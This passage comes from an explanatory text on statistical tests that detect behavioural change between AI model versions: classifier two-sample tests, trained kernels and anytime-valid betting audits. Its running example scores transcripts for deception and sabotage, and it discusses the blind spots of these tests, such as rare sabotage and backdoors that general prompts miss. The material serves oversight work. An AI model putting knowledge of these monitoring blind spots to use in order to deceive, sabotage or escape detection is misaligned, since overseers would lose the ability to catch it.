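where $\Delta_{ii'}$ is the true distance. If all models vary equally, every squared distance grows by the same amount and each model keeps its nearest neighbour. But if an update only makes a model's answers more random, the model will seem to move away from all the others, even though its average answer is the same. With at least two answers per prompt, the evaluator can estimate $v_i$ and subtract this effect.

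## Classifiers trained to tell two models apart

An evaluator who picks a histogram axis or a kernel decides in advance which differences between two models her test can detect. With a learned test statistic, the data partly determine which differences it can detect. Evaluators usually build one by training a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to assign labels, to predict which of the two models produced a transcript. If its predictions on new transcripts are better than chance, the models differ.

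### The test step by step

Jerome Friedman proposed the idea in 2003. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analysed a simple version with five steps:

1. Label every row of behaviour scores with the model it came from, using equal numbers from each.
2. Shuffle the rows and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set. For any row $z$, it outputs $f(z)$, an estimate of the probability that the row came from the new model.
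4. For each held-out row, guess "new" if $f(z)$ is above ½ and "old" otherwise. The test statistic is the accuracy, which is the share of correct guesses.
5. Compare the accuracy with what chance would produce.

If nothing has changed, the classifier's accuracy on $n$ independent held-out rows varies around 50% with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. For 500 rows this is 2.2 percentage points, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate reports a difference when the accuracy exceeds 53.7%. As *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) notes, the test is valid for any classifier. A bad classifier reduces the test's power but doesn't cause extra false alarms. As before, all transcripts from one prompt belong in the same part of the split.

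If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation for the power is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-z_\alpha/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. With 500 held-out rows, a classifier with a true accuracy of 59% gives a power of 99%, and one with 54.5% gives 64%. At 52%, the evaluator needs about 3,900 held-out rows for 80% power.

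### Why a classifier estimates the likelihood ratio

A classifier can estimate the likelihood ratio from samples, even though the evaluator doesn't know the two distributions. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, explain why. Most classifiers train by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the classifier assigns a lower probability to the correct label. If rows of type $z$ have probability $P_A(z)$ under one model and $P_B(z)$ under the other, their contribution to the penalty is

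$$-P_B(z)\ln f(z)-P_A(z)\ln\big(1-f(z)\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $f(z)$ to zero gives

$$f(z)=\frac{P_B(z)}{P_A(z)+P_B(z)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{f(z)}{1-f(z)}=\frac{P_B(z)}{P_A(z)}.$$

A perfectly trained classifier's odds for Model B therefore equal the likelihood ratio. In the running example, the deception and sabotage flags each appear in 10% of each model's transcripts, but they always appear together only in Model B's. A transcript with both flags gets $f=10/11$, one with neither gets 0.526, and one with exactly one flag gets 0. The corresponding odds match the likelihood ratios calculated earlier.

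The best accuracy also has a simple meaning. Let $R$ be the set of rows for which the classifier guesses B. With equal numbers from both models, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 P_B(R)+\tfrac12\big(1-P_A(R)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(P_B(R)-P_A(R)\big).$$

The difference in the last bracket can't exceed the total variation distance, and the best choice of $R$ makes them equal. The highest possible accuracy is therefore ½ plus half that distance. For Models A and B, whose distance is 0.18, this is 59%. A real classifier may be less accurate than this, so doubling its true margin over 50% gives a lower bound on the distance.

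### The choice of classifier limits what the test can detect

Suppose the evaluator trains a logistic regression on the two flags. It adds up one weight per flag and a constant, then converts the total into a probability. Because each flag is equally common in both models, no weight on either flag improves the predictions, and with unlimited data the best fit gives every transcript a probability of 50%. In a real training set, the weights will differ slightly from zero by chance, and the true accuracy will be 45.5%, 50% or 54.5%, depending on the signs and sizes of the weights.

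Now suppose she adds an interaction term, which is the product of the two flags and equals 1 only if both are present:

$$f=\sigma\big(w_0+w_1\,\text{deception}+w_2\,\text{sabotage}+w_3\,\text{deception}\times\text{sabotage}\big).$$

The classifier can now assign a high probability to transcripts with both flags and a low probability to those with only one. It reaches the maximum accuracy of 59%, four standard errors above chance on 500 held-out transcripts. The data and training method are unchanged, so the first classifier failed only because its formula could not express the difference.

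Adding every possible interaction can require more data than the evaluator has. For example, 37 behaviours form 666 pairs, and 500 training transcripts are too few to estimate that many weights reliably without further restrictions. A neural network can form combinations of scores without the evaluator listing them, but it also needs enough data to find the right ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with only 20 hidden units and found no significant improvement from more flexible classifiers.

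Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2024), in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing*, show what happens when a formula is too simple or too flexible. They drew two data sets of 50 points each and tested whether the points could come from a standard bell curve. For each test, they fitted an alternative distribution made of one or more bell curves and compared its fit to the data with that of the standard curve.

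| Fitted alternative | p-value for data from a slightly wider bell curve | p-value for data from a mixture of two bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bell curve | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| 2 bell curves | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 15 bell curves | 0.82 | 0.54 |

A single bell curve could not fit the mixture, so the test missed the difference. Fifteen curves could fit the random bumps in any sample of 50 points, including samples from the standard curve, so a good fit was no longer evidence of a difference. These two data sets only illustrate the trade-off between too little and too much flexibility, but it applies to every learned statistic.

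### Getting more out of the classifier than its accuracy

Accuracy ignores how confident the classifier is, so a transcript with $f=0.91$ counts the same as one with $f=0.53$, although the first is much stronger evidence for Model B. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that accuracy tests can't use the full sample for the test statistic and that they lose power because the statistic is discrete.

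One remedy is to compare the two models' average $f$. Friedman originally proposed treating $f$ as a new score and applying an ordinary one-dimensional test, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) builds a statistic that approximates the likelihood-ratio test. It also handles samples of unequal size by multiplying the odds by a known constant.

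The threshold matters as well. The textbook standard error allows for luck in how many held-out transcripts come from each model. The evaluator can remove that luck by holding out exactly 250 from each and shuffling their labels to find the threshold. For Models A and B, with a perfectly trained classifier, the results are:

| Statistic on 500 held-out transcripts | Expected distance from chance, in standard errors |
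|---|---|
| Accuracy, textbook threshold | 4.0 |
| Accuracy, balanced held-out set and shuffled labels | 7.0 |
| Average of $f$, balanced held-out set and shuffled labels | 8.0 |

Shuffling makes an even bigger difference for rare behaviours. Suppose the old model never sabotages and the new one does so in 1% of runs. A classifier can then be at most 50.5% accurate. If the evaluator holds out 1,000 transcripts from each model and finds ten cases of sabotage, all from the new model, the textbook formula gives a p-value of 33%. Shuffling gives 0.1%, because randomly shuffled labels would rarely assign all ten cases to the new model.

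The logarithm of the odds is closer to the ideal likelihood ratio than $f$ is, but riskier to use. Dax and colleagues warn that ratio estimates can become unstable when two distributions barely overlap. If no training transcript from Model B has a certain combination of flags, a classifier might give that combination odds close to zero. A single held-out transcript with that combination could then outweigh hundreds of others.

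### Kernels trained for power

A classifier aims to predict labels well, which isn't quite the same as detecting a difference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train a kernel directly for power. The kernel is

$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa\big(\phi(x),\phi(y)\big)+\epsilon\big]\,q(x,y),$$

where $\phi$ is a neural network that turns each result into a list of features, and $\kappa$ and $q$ are Gaussian kernels. The constant $\epsilon$, between 0 and 1, keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network discards important information.

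On the training set, a program adjusts the network and the other settings to maximise

$$J=\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the estimate of the squared MMD varies between samples when the distributions differ. A change to the kernel that increases the distance and the noise by the same factor therefore gains nothing. For large samples, the kernel with the highest $J$ has approximately the highest power. The program then keeps the kernel fixed and runs an ordinary permutation test on the held-out set.

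Liu and colleagues also show that classifier tests are closely related to this method. Comparing a classifier's accuracy with 50% is equivalent to an MMD test whose only feature is the classifier's guess, and comparing its average outputs on the two samples is equivalent to an MMD test whose only feature is the output itself. A classifier test fixes the whole scoring formula during training, whereas training a kernel fixes only which results count as similar, so the held-out data still determine where the two samples differ.

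They tested the methods with a false-alarm rate of 5% on physics data and images:

| Comparison | Classifier accuracy | Average classifier output | Gaussian kernel with trained bandwidth | Trained deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons, 4 measurements | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Real and computer-generated handwritten digits | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
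| Photographs in an old and a new test set (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

The first two rows show power averaged over several sample sizes. With only four measurements per example, training a deep kernel gave almost no more power than adjusting one bandwidth. The deep kernel was far better on images, where a useful similarity measure is much harder to write down. The makers of the new photograph set had earlier run what amounted to an accuracy test and found no difference from the old set, probably because the test had low power.

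The training objective mattered as much as the kernel. When trained with cross-entropy, a deep kernel had an average statistical power of 0.60 over four data sets, compared with 0.66 for a classifier's average output. Training for power instead raised the deep kernel to 0.76 and the average output to 0.70, although the average output did worse with this training on the Higgs data.

For judge scores, the closest parallel is the earlier example in which 38 irrelevant flags made the exact-match kernel fail. A kernel could be trained to ignore those 38 if the training set is large enough to show which two flags matter.

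### One neuron instead of a network

The Radon-Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a learned statistic with a much simpler formula. Paik, Celentano and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Probability Metrics Meet Neural Networks*, define it as

$$T_k=\max_{\|w\|=1,\;b\ge0}\left|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m(w^\top x_i-b)_+^k-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(w^\top y_i-b)_+^k\right|.$$

The weights $w$ combine a result's scores into one number, and $b$ is a threshold on that number. The plus sign means results below the threshold count as zero. With $k=0$, each result above the threshold counts as one, so the statistic is the largest Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap that any weighted sum of the scores can produce. With higher $k$, results further above the threshold count for more, which makes the test more sensitive to extremes.

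The expression $(w^\top x-b)_+^k$ is a single neuron of a neural network. Paik and colleagues proved that even a wide network with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of its weights can't produce a larger gap than the best single neuron. They can therefore use standard neural-network software to search for that neuron. The search may miss the true maximum, but if the evaluator repeats the same search after every shuffle, the false-alarm rate remains correct and she needn't hold any data back.

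For Models A and B, the statistic with $k=0$ is 0.09, half the total variation distance. A weighted sum with one threshold can isolate transcripts with both flags or those with neither, but not those with exactly one. The weighted sum still detects the difference between the models but captures only part of it.

Paik and colleagues compared the test with the energy distance and a Gaussian-kernel MMD test, using 512 results from each distribution in 2 to 16 dimensions. When the distributions differed along one direction, the test with the best choice of $k$ always had the highest power or close to it. Its advantage was clearest when one variable shifted slightly and the others varied three times as much. In that case, the test with $k=0$ lost power slowly as they added dimensions, while the other methods lost it quickly. However, when every variable became slightly more spread out, the energy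 distance and MMD tests had the most power.

No single $k$ was best in every experiment. An evaluator can run the test with several values of $k$ and use the smallest p-value as a new test statistic, computing its threshold from the same shuffles. In the experiments, this often performed nearly as well as the best single $k$.

### Learning against a large reference sample

Particle physicists compare collision data with the predictions of established theory to look for any discrepancy that could be a sign of new physics. They can simulate the theory as often as they like, so the reference sample can be much larger than the sample under test. Similarly, an AI auditor with a copy of the reference model's weights can generate as many reference outputs as her computing resources allow.

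A large reference sample makes plain accuracy less useful. Suppose there are ten transcripts from Model A for every one from Model B. Even a transcript with both flags is equally likely to come from either model, and any other transcript is more likely to come from A, so no classifier can do better than always guessing A, which is right 91% of the time. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* suggests moving the classifier's cut-off. Lowering the cut-off for guessing B from 1/2 to 1/11 restores the original division between rows that favour A and rows that favour B.

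The New Physics Learning Machine uses the likelihood ratio instead. It trains a function $g(z)$ to approximate the logarithm of the ratio between the tested and reference distributions. With $n$ reference results and $m$ tested results, the statistic is

$$t=-2\left[\frac mn\sum_{\text{reference}}\big(e^{g(z)}-1\big)-\sum_{\text{tested}}g(z)\right].$$

If $g$ is exactly right, $e^{g}$ averages 1 over the reference distribution, so the first sum is close to zero and the statistic $t$ is about twice the log-likelihood ratio of the tested data. The first sum prevents the method from inflating $t$ by adding a constant to $g$, because the penalty would grow faster than the reward.

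The method trains and evaluates $g$ on the same data, which makes $t$ large even when nothing has changed. To allow for this, the physicists repeat the procedure many times with both samples drawn from the reference, and use those values of $t$ to set the threshold. Grosso and colleagues found the method generally more sensitive than classifier accuracy. Evaluating on the training data and using the likelihood ratio both helped make it more sensitive. Several of them had developed the method, and most of their test problems came from physics.

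### When fixed statistics win

A learned statistic should outperform simple ones before evaluators adopt it. Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, provide a baseline of simple statistics for testing programs that generate synthetic physics data. They compared five fixed statistics in up to 100 dimensions. Statistics that reduce the data to single dimensions, such as the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic over all variables, were about as sensitive as multivariate ones and much faster. They also warn that learned tests may react strongly to minor differences, which makes a positive result hard to interpret.

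The same team then added the learned method in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2025). They altered data in seven ways, such as shifting the averages, weakening the correlations or adding noise, and measured the smallest alteration each statistic could detect with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the table below, the learned method "won" if it detected the smallest alteration.

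| Data | Dimensions | Results per sample | Alterations on which the learned method won | Seconds per test, learned method | Seconds per test, fastest fixed statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jets of particles, summary features | 3 | 20,000 | 7 of 7 | 4.5 | 0.27 |
| Correlated bell curves | 20 | 20,000 | 7 of 7 | 4.4 | 0.011 |
| Mixture of five bell curves | 20 | 50,000 | 5 of 7 | 6.2 | 0.016 |
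| Jets, features of individual particles | 90 | 20,000 | 2 of 7 | 6.2 | 0.27 |

Some of the learned method's wins were within the margin of error, but others were very large. On the three jet features, it detected a shift in the averages more than 300 times smaller than any fixed statistic could. A gain this large probably depends on something particular to these data, such as features so closely related that a tiny shift breaks the relationship between them.

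On the 90 particle features, fixed statistics did better than the learned method on five alterations. The Fréchet Gaussian distance, which compares averages and covariances, could detect a weakening of the correlations about four times smaller than the learned method could. Grossi and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian kernels in their version of the learned method lose sensitivity in high dimensions, as kernel tests often do. A neural network might do better, but they didn't test one.

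The average Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic performed best on both kinds of added noise in the mixture data, detecting noise about five times smaller. But like separate histograms, it was completely insensitive to changes in correlation, which the learned method detects well.

For the correlated bell curves, the team could also compute the exact likelihood ratio for four of the alterations. The exact ratio detected changes five to nine times smaller than the learned method did, even with 20,000 results per sample. Grossi and colleagues found that the learned method improves with sample size, and a behavioural audit with a few thousand transcripts would give it much less data.

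Trained classifiers can do better than fixed statistics even with small samples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared machine-learning papers on different subjects, with only 138 to 394 examples for testing. A small neural network had a power of 100% for all five pairs of subjects, while an MMD test with a fixed type of kernel had between 88% and 100%. The task was easy because the papers differed in obvious ways. A classical fixed test did best at telling a bell curve from a one-dimensional distribution with heavier tails, and the network came close.

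Training a classifier can also be unnecessary when the kind of difference to expect is already known. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Spiess (2019), in *Machine-Learning Tests for Effects on Multiple Outcomes*, propose using the outcomes of a medical or social experiment to predict who received the treatment. They also describe two cases in which a simpler test is enough. In one, the treatment changes only the averages of the outcomes and not their variances or correlations, so researchers can use a joint test of averages, like the Hotelling test that Bhardwaj used.

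In the other case, the treatment acts through a single factor with known loadings, so the evaluator can add up the outcomes, weighting each by its loading divided by the variance of its specific part. If both scores have a variance of 1, a behaviour with a loading of 0.9 gets about five times the weight of one with 0.6. This fixed sum would be the better choice if an update moved every behaviour along one general safety factor. The earlier evidence on factors shows that evaluators can't safely assume updates work this way.

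### Comparing road tests of self-driving cars

A classifier test can also show whether two systems faced the same test conditions. Unequal conditions are a serious problem for self-driving cars, because developers can't control the traffic that each software version meets on the road. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) applied the method to road-test recordings from the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi. Their main data set has about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, in which another road user cuts in.

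A neural network first compressed each recording into 64 numbers (latent features). A smaller network then classified which of two sets each recording came from. The driving software was the same in both sets, so any difference came mainly from the roads and traffic. Accuracy was 53.3% when the sets came from different weeks in the same region, and 66.5% when they came from different regions in the same week. These figures correspond to total variation distances of at least about 0.07 and 0.33. If a developer tested an old version of the software in one region and a new version in another, a large part of any apparent improvement could come from easier traffic.

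Lu and colleagues also used the classifier to find what had changed between weeks. They averaged its predicted probabilities over groups of similar recordings and looked for groups with averages far from ½. These groups pointed to more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in and temporary changes to the road. The researchers adjusted one week's rate of uncomfortable driving to the conditions of two later periods by giving such recordings more or less weight. The adjusted rates were within 1% of the actual ones.

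The test detected a difference whether the classifier used 10, 64 or 128 latent features, with accuracy between 54% and 56%, but the explanation of that difference changed. The groups of recordings identified with 10 features were almost entirely different from those identified with 64, and no distinct groups were found with 128. Accuracy also varied with the type of classifier, although regions always differed more than weeks.

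A simulated example in the same study shows why evaluators should report the accuracy as well as the p-value. Two changes that gave accuracies of 53.1% and 64.9% both had a p-value of 0.012, about the smallest that 80 shuffles can produce.

Behavioural audits have a similar problem when an investigator model improvises the scenarios. An evaluator could train a classifier on the investigator's opening messages, which the tested model has not yet influenced. If the classifier can predict which model the investigator was about to test, the two models did not face the same audit.

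### What a learned statistic costs

Transcripts used to train a classifier can't also be used as held-out test data. In the running example, the evaluator trained on 500 of her 1,000 transcripts, and even with a perfect classifier, the average of $f$ on the rest was only 8.0 standard errors from chance. If she had known the best formula in advance, she could have applied it to all 1,000 and reached 11.4. Training on fewer transcripts leaves more for the test but produces a worse classifier. For trained kernels, the theoretical analysis by Liu and colleagues suggests that the share of data used for training should shrink as the total grows. Methods that use the same data for training and testing need extra checks or repeated training.

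Repeated training made the New Physics Learning Machine slow to calibrate. To set the threshold for the correlated bell curves, Grossi and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on reference data, which took about 12 hours, while the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic took less than two minutes. Before those runs, they had to choose the kernel width, the number of kernels and how strongly to penalise complicated functions. In one comparison, two versions with different settings were sensitive to different alterations of the same data. An evaluator should therefore choose these settings using reference data alone, as Grossi and colleagues did, and publish them with the result.

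The classifier's accuracy is hard to interpret in terms of safety. If one model uses a new greeting, a classifier trained on text could reach nearly 100% accuracy, while sabotage in 1% of runs can't by itself raise accuracy above 50.5%. An accuracy of 59% could mean that 18% of one model's transcripts are of a kind the other never produces, or that every transcript is only slightly more typical of one model than of the other.

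Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at which features the classifier relies on and which examples it labels most confidently. In the running example, transcripts with exactly one flag get the lowest $f$ and those with both flags get the highest, so an evaluator who reads the transcripts at both extremes would soon notice the pattern. With dozens of scores and a neural network, the pattern may be much harder to describe, and it may be a shortcut such as answer length. Ludwig and colleagues call interpreting such signals an open challenge.

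## Learned tests that update as results arrive

A classifier test needs a number of transcripts fixed in advance, and evaluators can't choose that number well if they don't know how much two models differ. They would rather check results as they arrive and stop as soon as the answer is clear, but with an ordinary test this makes false alarms much more common.

### Why repeated checks inflate false alarms

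Each new batch of transcripts may push the statistic past the threshold by chance, and a tester who stops at the first alarm never sees the statistic fall back. If she compares two averages after each equal-sized batch and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 8% with two checks, 14% with five and 19% with ten.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey experiment with no real effect and ran a test at the 5% level after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. About 35% of the simulations gave a false alarm. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that, with most ordinary tests, a tester who continues for long enough is certain to get a false alarm. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated testers who waited to stop until they had enough data to detect an effect of the size they were seeing. Their false-alarm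 rate was still more than double the intended rate by 10,000 observations.

An evaluator who plans exactly ten checks can keep the false-alarm rate below a set limit by using a stricter threshold for each check. With an anytime-valid test, she doesn't need to plan the number of checks, because the rate stays below the limit however often she checks and whenever she stops.

### Testing by betting

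Testing by betting is one way to build such tests. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the two models differ. The tester must fix each bet before seeing the results it applies to, and no bet may make the wealth negative. If the models are the same, the expected wealth after a bet must be no higher than the wealth before it. The tester reports a difference when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, this threshold is 20.

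Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, gives the guarantee. If $W_t$ is the wealth after $t$ bets and the models are the same, then

$$P\big(W_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some}\ t\big)\le\alpha.$$

A gambler with no advantage has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying her wealth by 20. Suppose she starts with 1 and stops as soon as she reaches 20. Her average final wealth can't exceed 1, but if she reached 20 in more than 5% of games, those games alone would bring the average above 1.

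*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) applied this idea to two-sample tests without assuming a particular form for the distributions. The larger the difference between the distributions, the faster the wealth grows and the sooner the test stops.

### A neural network that places the bets

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a neural network as the gambler. In each round, the reference model and the tested model answer the same prompt. A behaviour function, which is a judge that gives scores from 0 to 1, assigns the two answers scores $b$ and $b'$. The network $\phi$, trained only on earlier rounds, turns each score into a number whose size can't exceed a limit below ½. The test then multiplies the wealth by the betting score

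$$S=\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance for small changes. If the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, the test reports a difference and stops. Otherwise, the network retrains on all the results so far, with the aim of maximising the average of $\log(1+\phi(b)-\phi(b'))$, and the next round begins.

With a tolerance of zero, the formula is the one in *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (2023), which Richter and colleagues extended. The network learns to give high values to scores typical of the reference model and low values to scores typical of the tested model. If the two models have the same distribution, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ have the same average, so the expected multiplier is 1. This would not hold if the network trained on a result before betting on it, because it could then bet on random quirks of that result. The evaluator uses each result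 first for testing and then for training, so she doesn't have to set any transcripts aside, as she would for a classifier test.

Models A and B from the running example show how fast the wealth can grow. Suppose the network sees both flags, has a limit of 0.25, and has already learned the best function, which is +0.25 for transcripts with exactly one flag and −0.25 for all others. With A as the reference model and a tolerance of zero, each pair has one of three effects:

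| Which transcript has exactly one flag | Wealth multiplied by | Probability if the tested model is B | Probability if the tested model is also A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reference model's | 1.5 | 18% | 14.8% |
| Only the tested model's | 0.5 | 0% | 14.8% |
| Both or neither | 1 | 82% | 70.5% |

If the tested model is B, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.18 × ln 1.5 = 0.073 per pair. A 5% test ends when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 41 pairs. Forré and Brenner (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing* that this calculation slightly underestimates the average number of pairs, because the wealth usually overshoots the threshold. In this example, the wealth needs eight gains of 50% to pass 20, which takes about 44 pairs.

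If the tested model is also A, gains and losses are equally likely and the multiplier averages 1. But a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves 75% of the wealth, so in a typical run the wealth shrinks by about 4% per pair.

Learning the function takes more pairs. An untrained network that bets almost nothing leaves the wealth near 1. If it learns the opposite pattern from a few unlucky results, it loses half its wealth each time the reference transcript is the only one in the pair with exactly one flag, and it must win that wealth back later.

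An auditor who can generate unlimited transcripts from the reference model needs fewer transcripts from the tested model. Forré and Brenner's test compares each new result with a group of reference results instead of one. With large groups and a perfectly learned likelihood ratio, each new result multiplies the wealth by its likelihood ratio, which is 10 for a transcript from B with both flags. The test would then need about 11 transcripts from B on average.

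### What the tolerance allows

An update almost always changes a model's behaviour a little, so a test for any change will eventually report one. The tolerance $\epsilon$ limits what Richter and colleagues call the neural net distance:

$$D=\sup_{\phi}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(b)]-\mathbb{E}[\phi(b')]\Big).$$

This distance is the largest gap in averages that any function available to the network can produce. If the network can represent every function within its limit, it is twice the limit times the total variation distance. For Models A and B, it is 2 × 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.09. When the true distance is at most $\epsilon$, the expected multiplier is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which never exceeds 1, so Ville's inequality still applies.

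The tolerance slows the test because it subtracts $\epsilon$ from the logarithm of the wealth for every pair. With a tolerance of 0.03, growth in the running example falls from 0.073 to 0.043, and the test needs about 70 pairs. With a tolerance of 0.08, the wealth tends to shrink even though the distance of 0.09 is above the tolerance, so the test would usually miss the change however long it ran. This is a counterexample to the statement by Richter and colleagues that some function always makes the wealth grow when the distance exceeds the tolerance.

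An evaluator can close the gap by including the tolerance $\epsilon$ in the bet, so that the wealth is multiplied by $1+\lambda(\phi(b)-\phi(b')-\epsilon)$. If the distance exceeds the tolerance, a small enough $\lambda$ makes the wealth grow. For a distance of 0.09 and a tolerance of 0.08, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.3, and the test takes roughly 2,100 pairs.

### Toxicity and translation experiments

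Richter and colleagues first tested for any change in toxicity. They removed the safety training from small Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models by fine-tuning them on harmful answers, and saved ten checkpoints (intermediate versions) of each. The behaviour function was Perspective API, a program that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further from the original. Results for the other two models were similar.

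To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%, which means at most one false alarm in the 24 repetitions for each model. The mathematical guarantee is therefore much stronger evidence than the experiment. Their comparison with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test repeated after every 25 prompts is also limited by the small number of runs. That test gave false alarms in two of 24 runs (8.3%) for each of two models, but a test with a true rate of 5% would give two or more a third of the time.

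They then fine-tuned five versions of Llama, each on a different group of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics or describing code, and all five became more toxic on average. The test detected all five every time when the tolerance was 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama and the same model with different sampling settings. The detection rate for a version fell as the tolerance approached that version's distance from the original.

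In the translation experiment, the behaviour function was BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Richter and colleagues chose to tolerate a change as large as the one caused by adding examples to Llama's prompt, which raised its average score from 0.168 to 0.177. This gave a tolerance of about 0.0072. The test compared Llama with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model with an average score of 0.297, and detected a difference in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. This difference was an improvement, which can trigger the alarm because the test detects changes in either direction.

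With larger models, the same rule gave a very different tolerance. Adding examples raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score from 0.079 to 0.121, which set the tolerance at 0.0604. The test then never detected a difference between this Llama and the larger Aya model, which scored 0.123. A rise of more than half in the average score therefore counted as acceptable. A safety evaluator who sets a tolerance this way should first check that the change used to set it is harmless.

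The distance is also hard to estimate. For two of the toxic checkpoints, the estimate kept rising until the researchers ran out of prompts, because a network trained on more data detects more differences. If an evaluator underestimates the distance to an acceptable version and uses that figure as the tolerance, a long enough test may flag that version.

### Testing several behaviours at once

In all of these experiments, the network received one score per answer, so the test could not detect any difference that left the distribution of that score unchanged. With only the deception flag or only the sabotage flag as input, no network would gain on average by betting that Models A and B differ. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test can miss isolated changes such as backdoors, which may not appear on general prompts.

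A multidimensional version would give the network all $d$ scores for each transcript, as in the running example. The betting formula and its guarantee would stay the same. However, the evaluator would need prompts on which all the behaviours can occur, and the network would need enough results to find the combinations that matter. Richter and colleagues describe this extension but report no experiments with it.

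It also allows only one tolerance for the whole set of scores. An evaluator may want to accept a large change in warmth but almost none in sabotage. Richter and colleagues suggest running a separate test for each behaviour with a Bonferroni correction. With 37 behaviours, each gambler would have to reach 740 instead of 20, which takes about 2.2 times as many pairs at the same growth rate.

### Audits that choose their next case

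Because a bet only has to be fixed before its result, the tester can also use earlier results to choose the next case. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses this to look for groups of cases where a single model performs below a required level. The auditor retrains a network after each result and concentrates on the cases where the network predicts the worst performance.

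They tried it on a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category, and the required level was 83%. An auditor who knew the worst category and its accuracy would multiply her wealth by 0.42/0.17 for each error and by 0.58/0.83 for each correct answer, and her wealth would reach 20 after about 17 cases. The adaptive auditor had to find the weak categories itself, and it learned to sample them more often.

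A second gambler bets that the auditor's search will not find a failing group. If this gambler wins, the model passes the audit, but only after a minimum number of cases that the auditor sets in advance. In simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a serious weakness, so how informative a pass is depends on the quality of the search. Because the auditor chooses cases deliberately, the results also can't show how often the model fails overall.

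Two other tests from 2026 reduce the number of human labels needed to check an update. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) has people label only the cases where the old and new versions give different answers, since identical answers can't change the accuracy. If the versions disagree less often than the tolerance, the update passes without any labels, and 56% of harmless updates passed this way. The method doesn't cover open-ended answers scored by a judge, so it suits multiple-choice tests better than most behavioural audits.

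Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, decide whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. The third verdict is an advantage over the test by Richter and colleagues, which can only report a difference or continue. An AI judge predicts each outcome, and people label selected cases to correct its errors. On a set of exam questions, labelling mainly the cases where the judge was unsure took more than nine times as many labels. If people rarely check the judge's confident predictions, each check has to count for many cases, and one wrong prediction could bankrupt the gambler unless every bet is tiny. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) also uses judges' scores to set the probability that a person checks each case. A safety evaluator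 could replace "correct" with "safe" in the three-way test, but would still learn about only one average.

Continuous monitoring is also difficult because a change may come long after the test starts. If Model A stayed the same for 100 pairs while the gambler kept betting on the pattern in the example, her wealth would typically fall to about 0.014. After a switch to Model B, she would then need about 99 pairs, instead of 41, to reach a wealth of 20. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a new gambler starts with a wealth of 1 at every observation, and the monitor adds up the wealth of all the gamblers.

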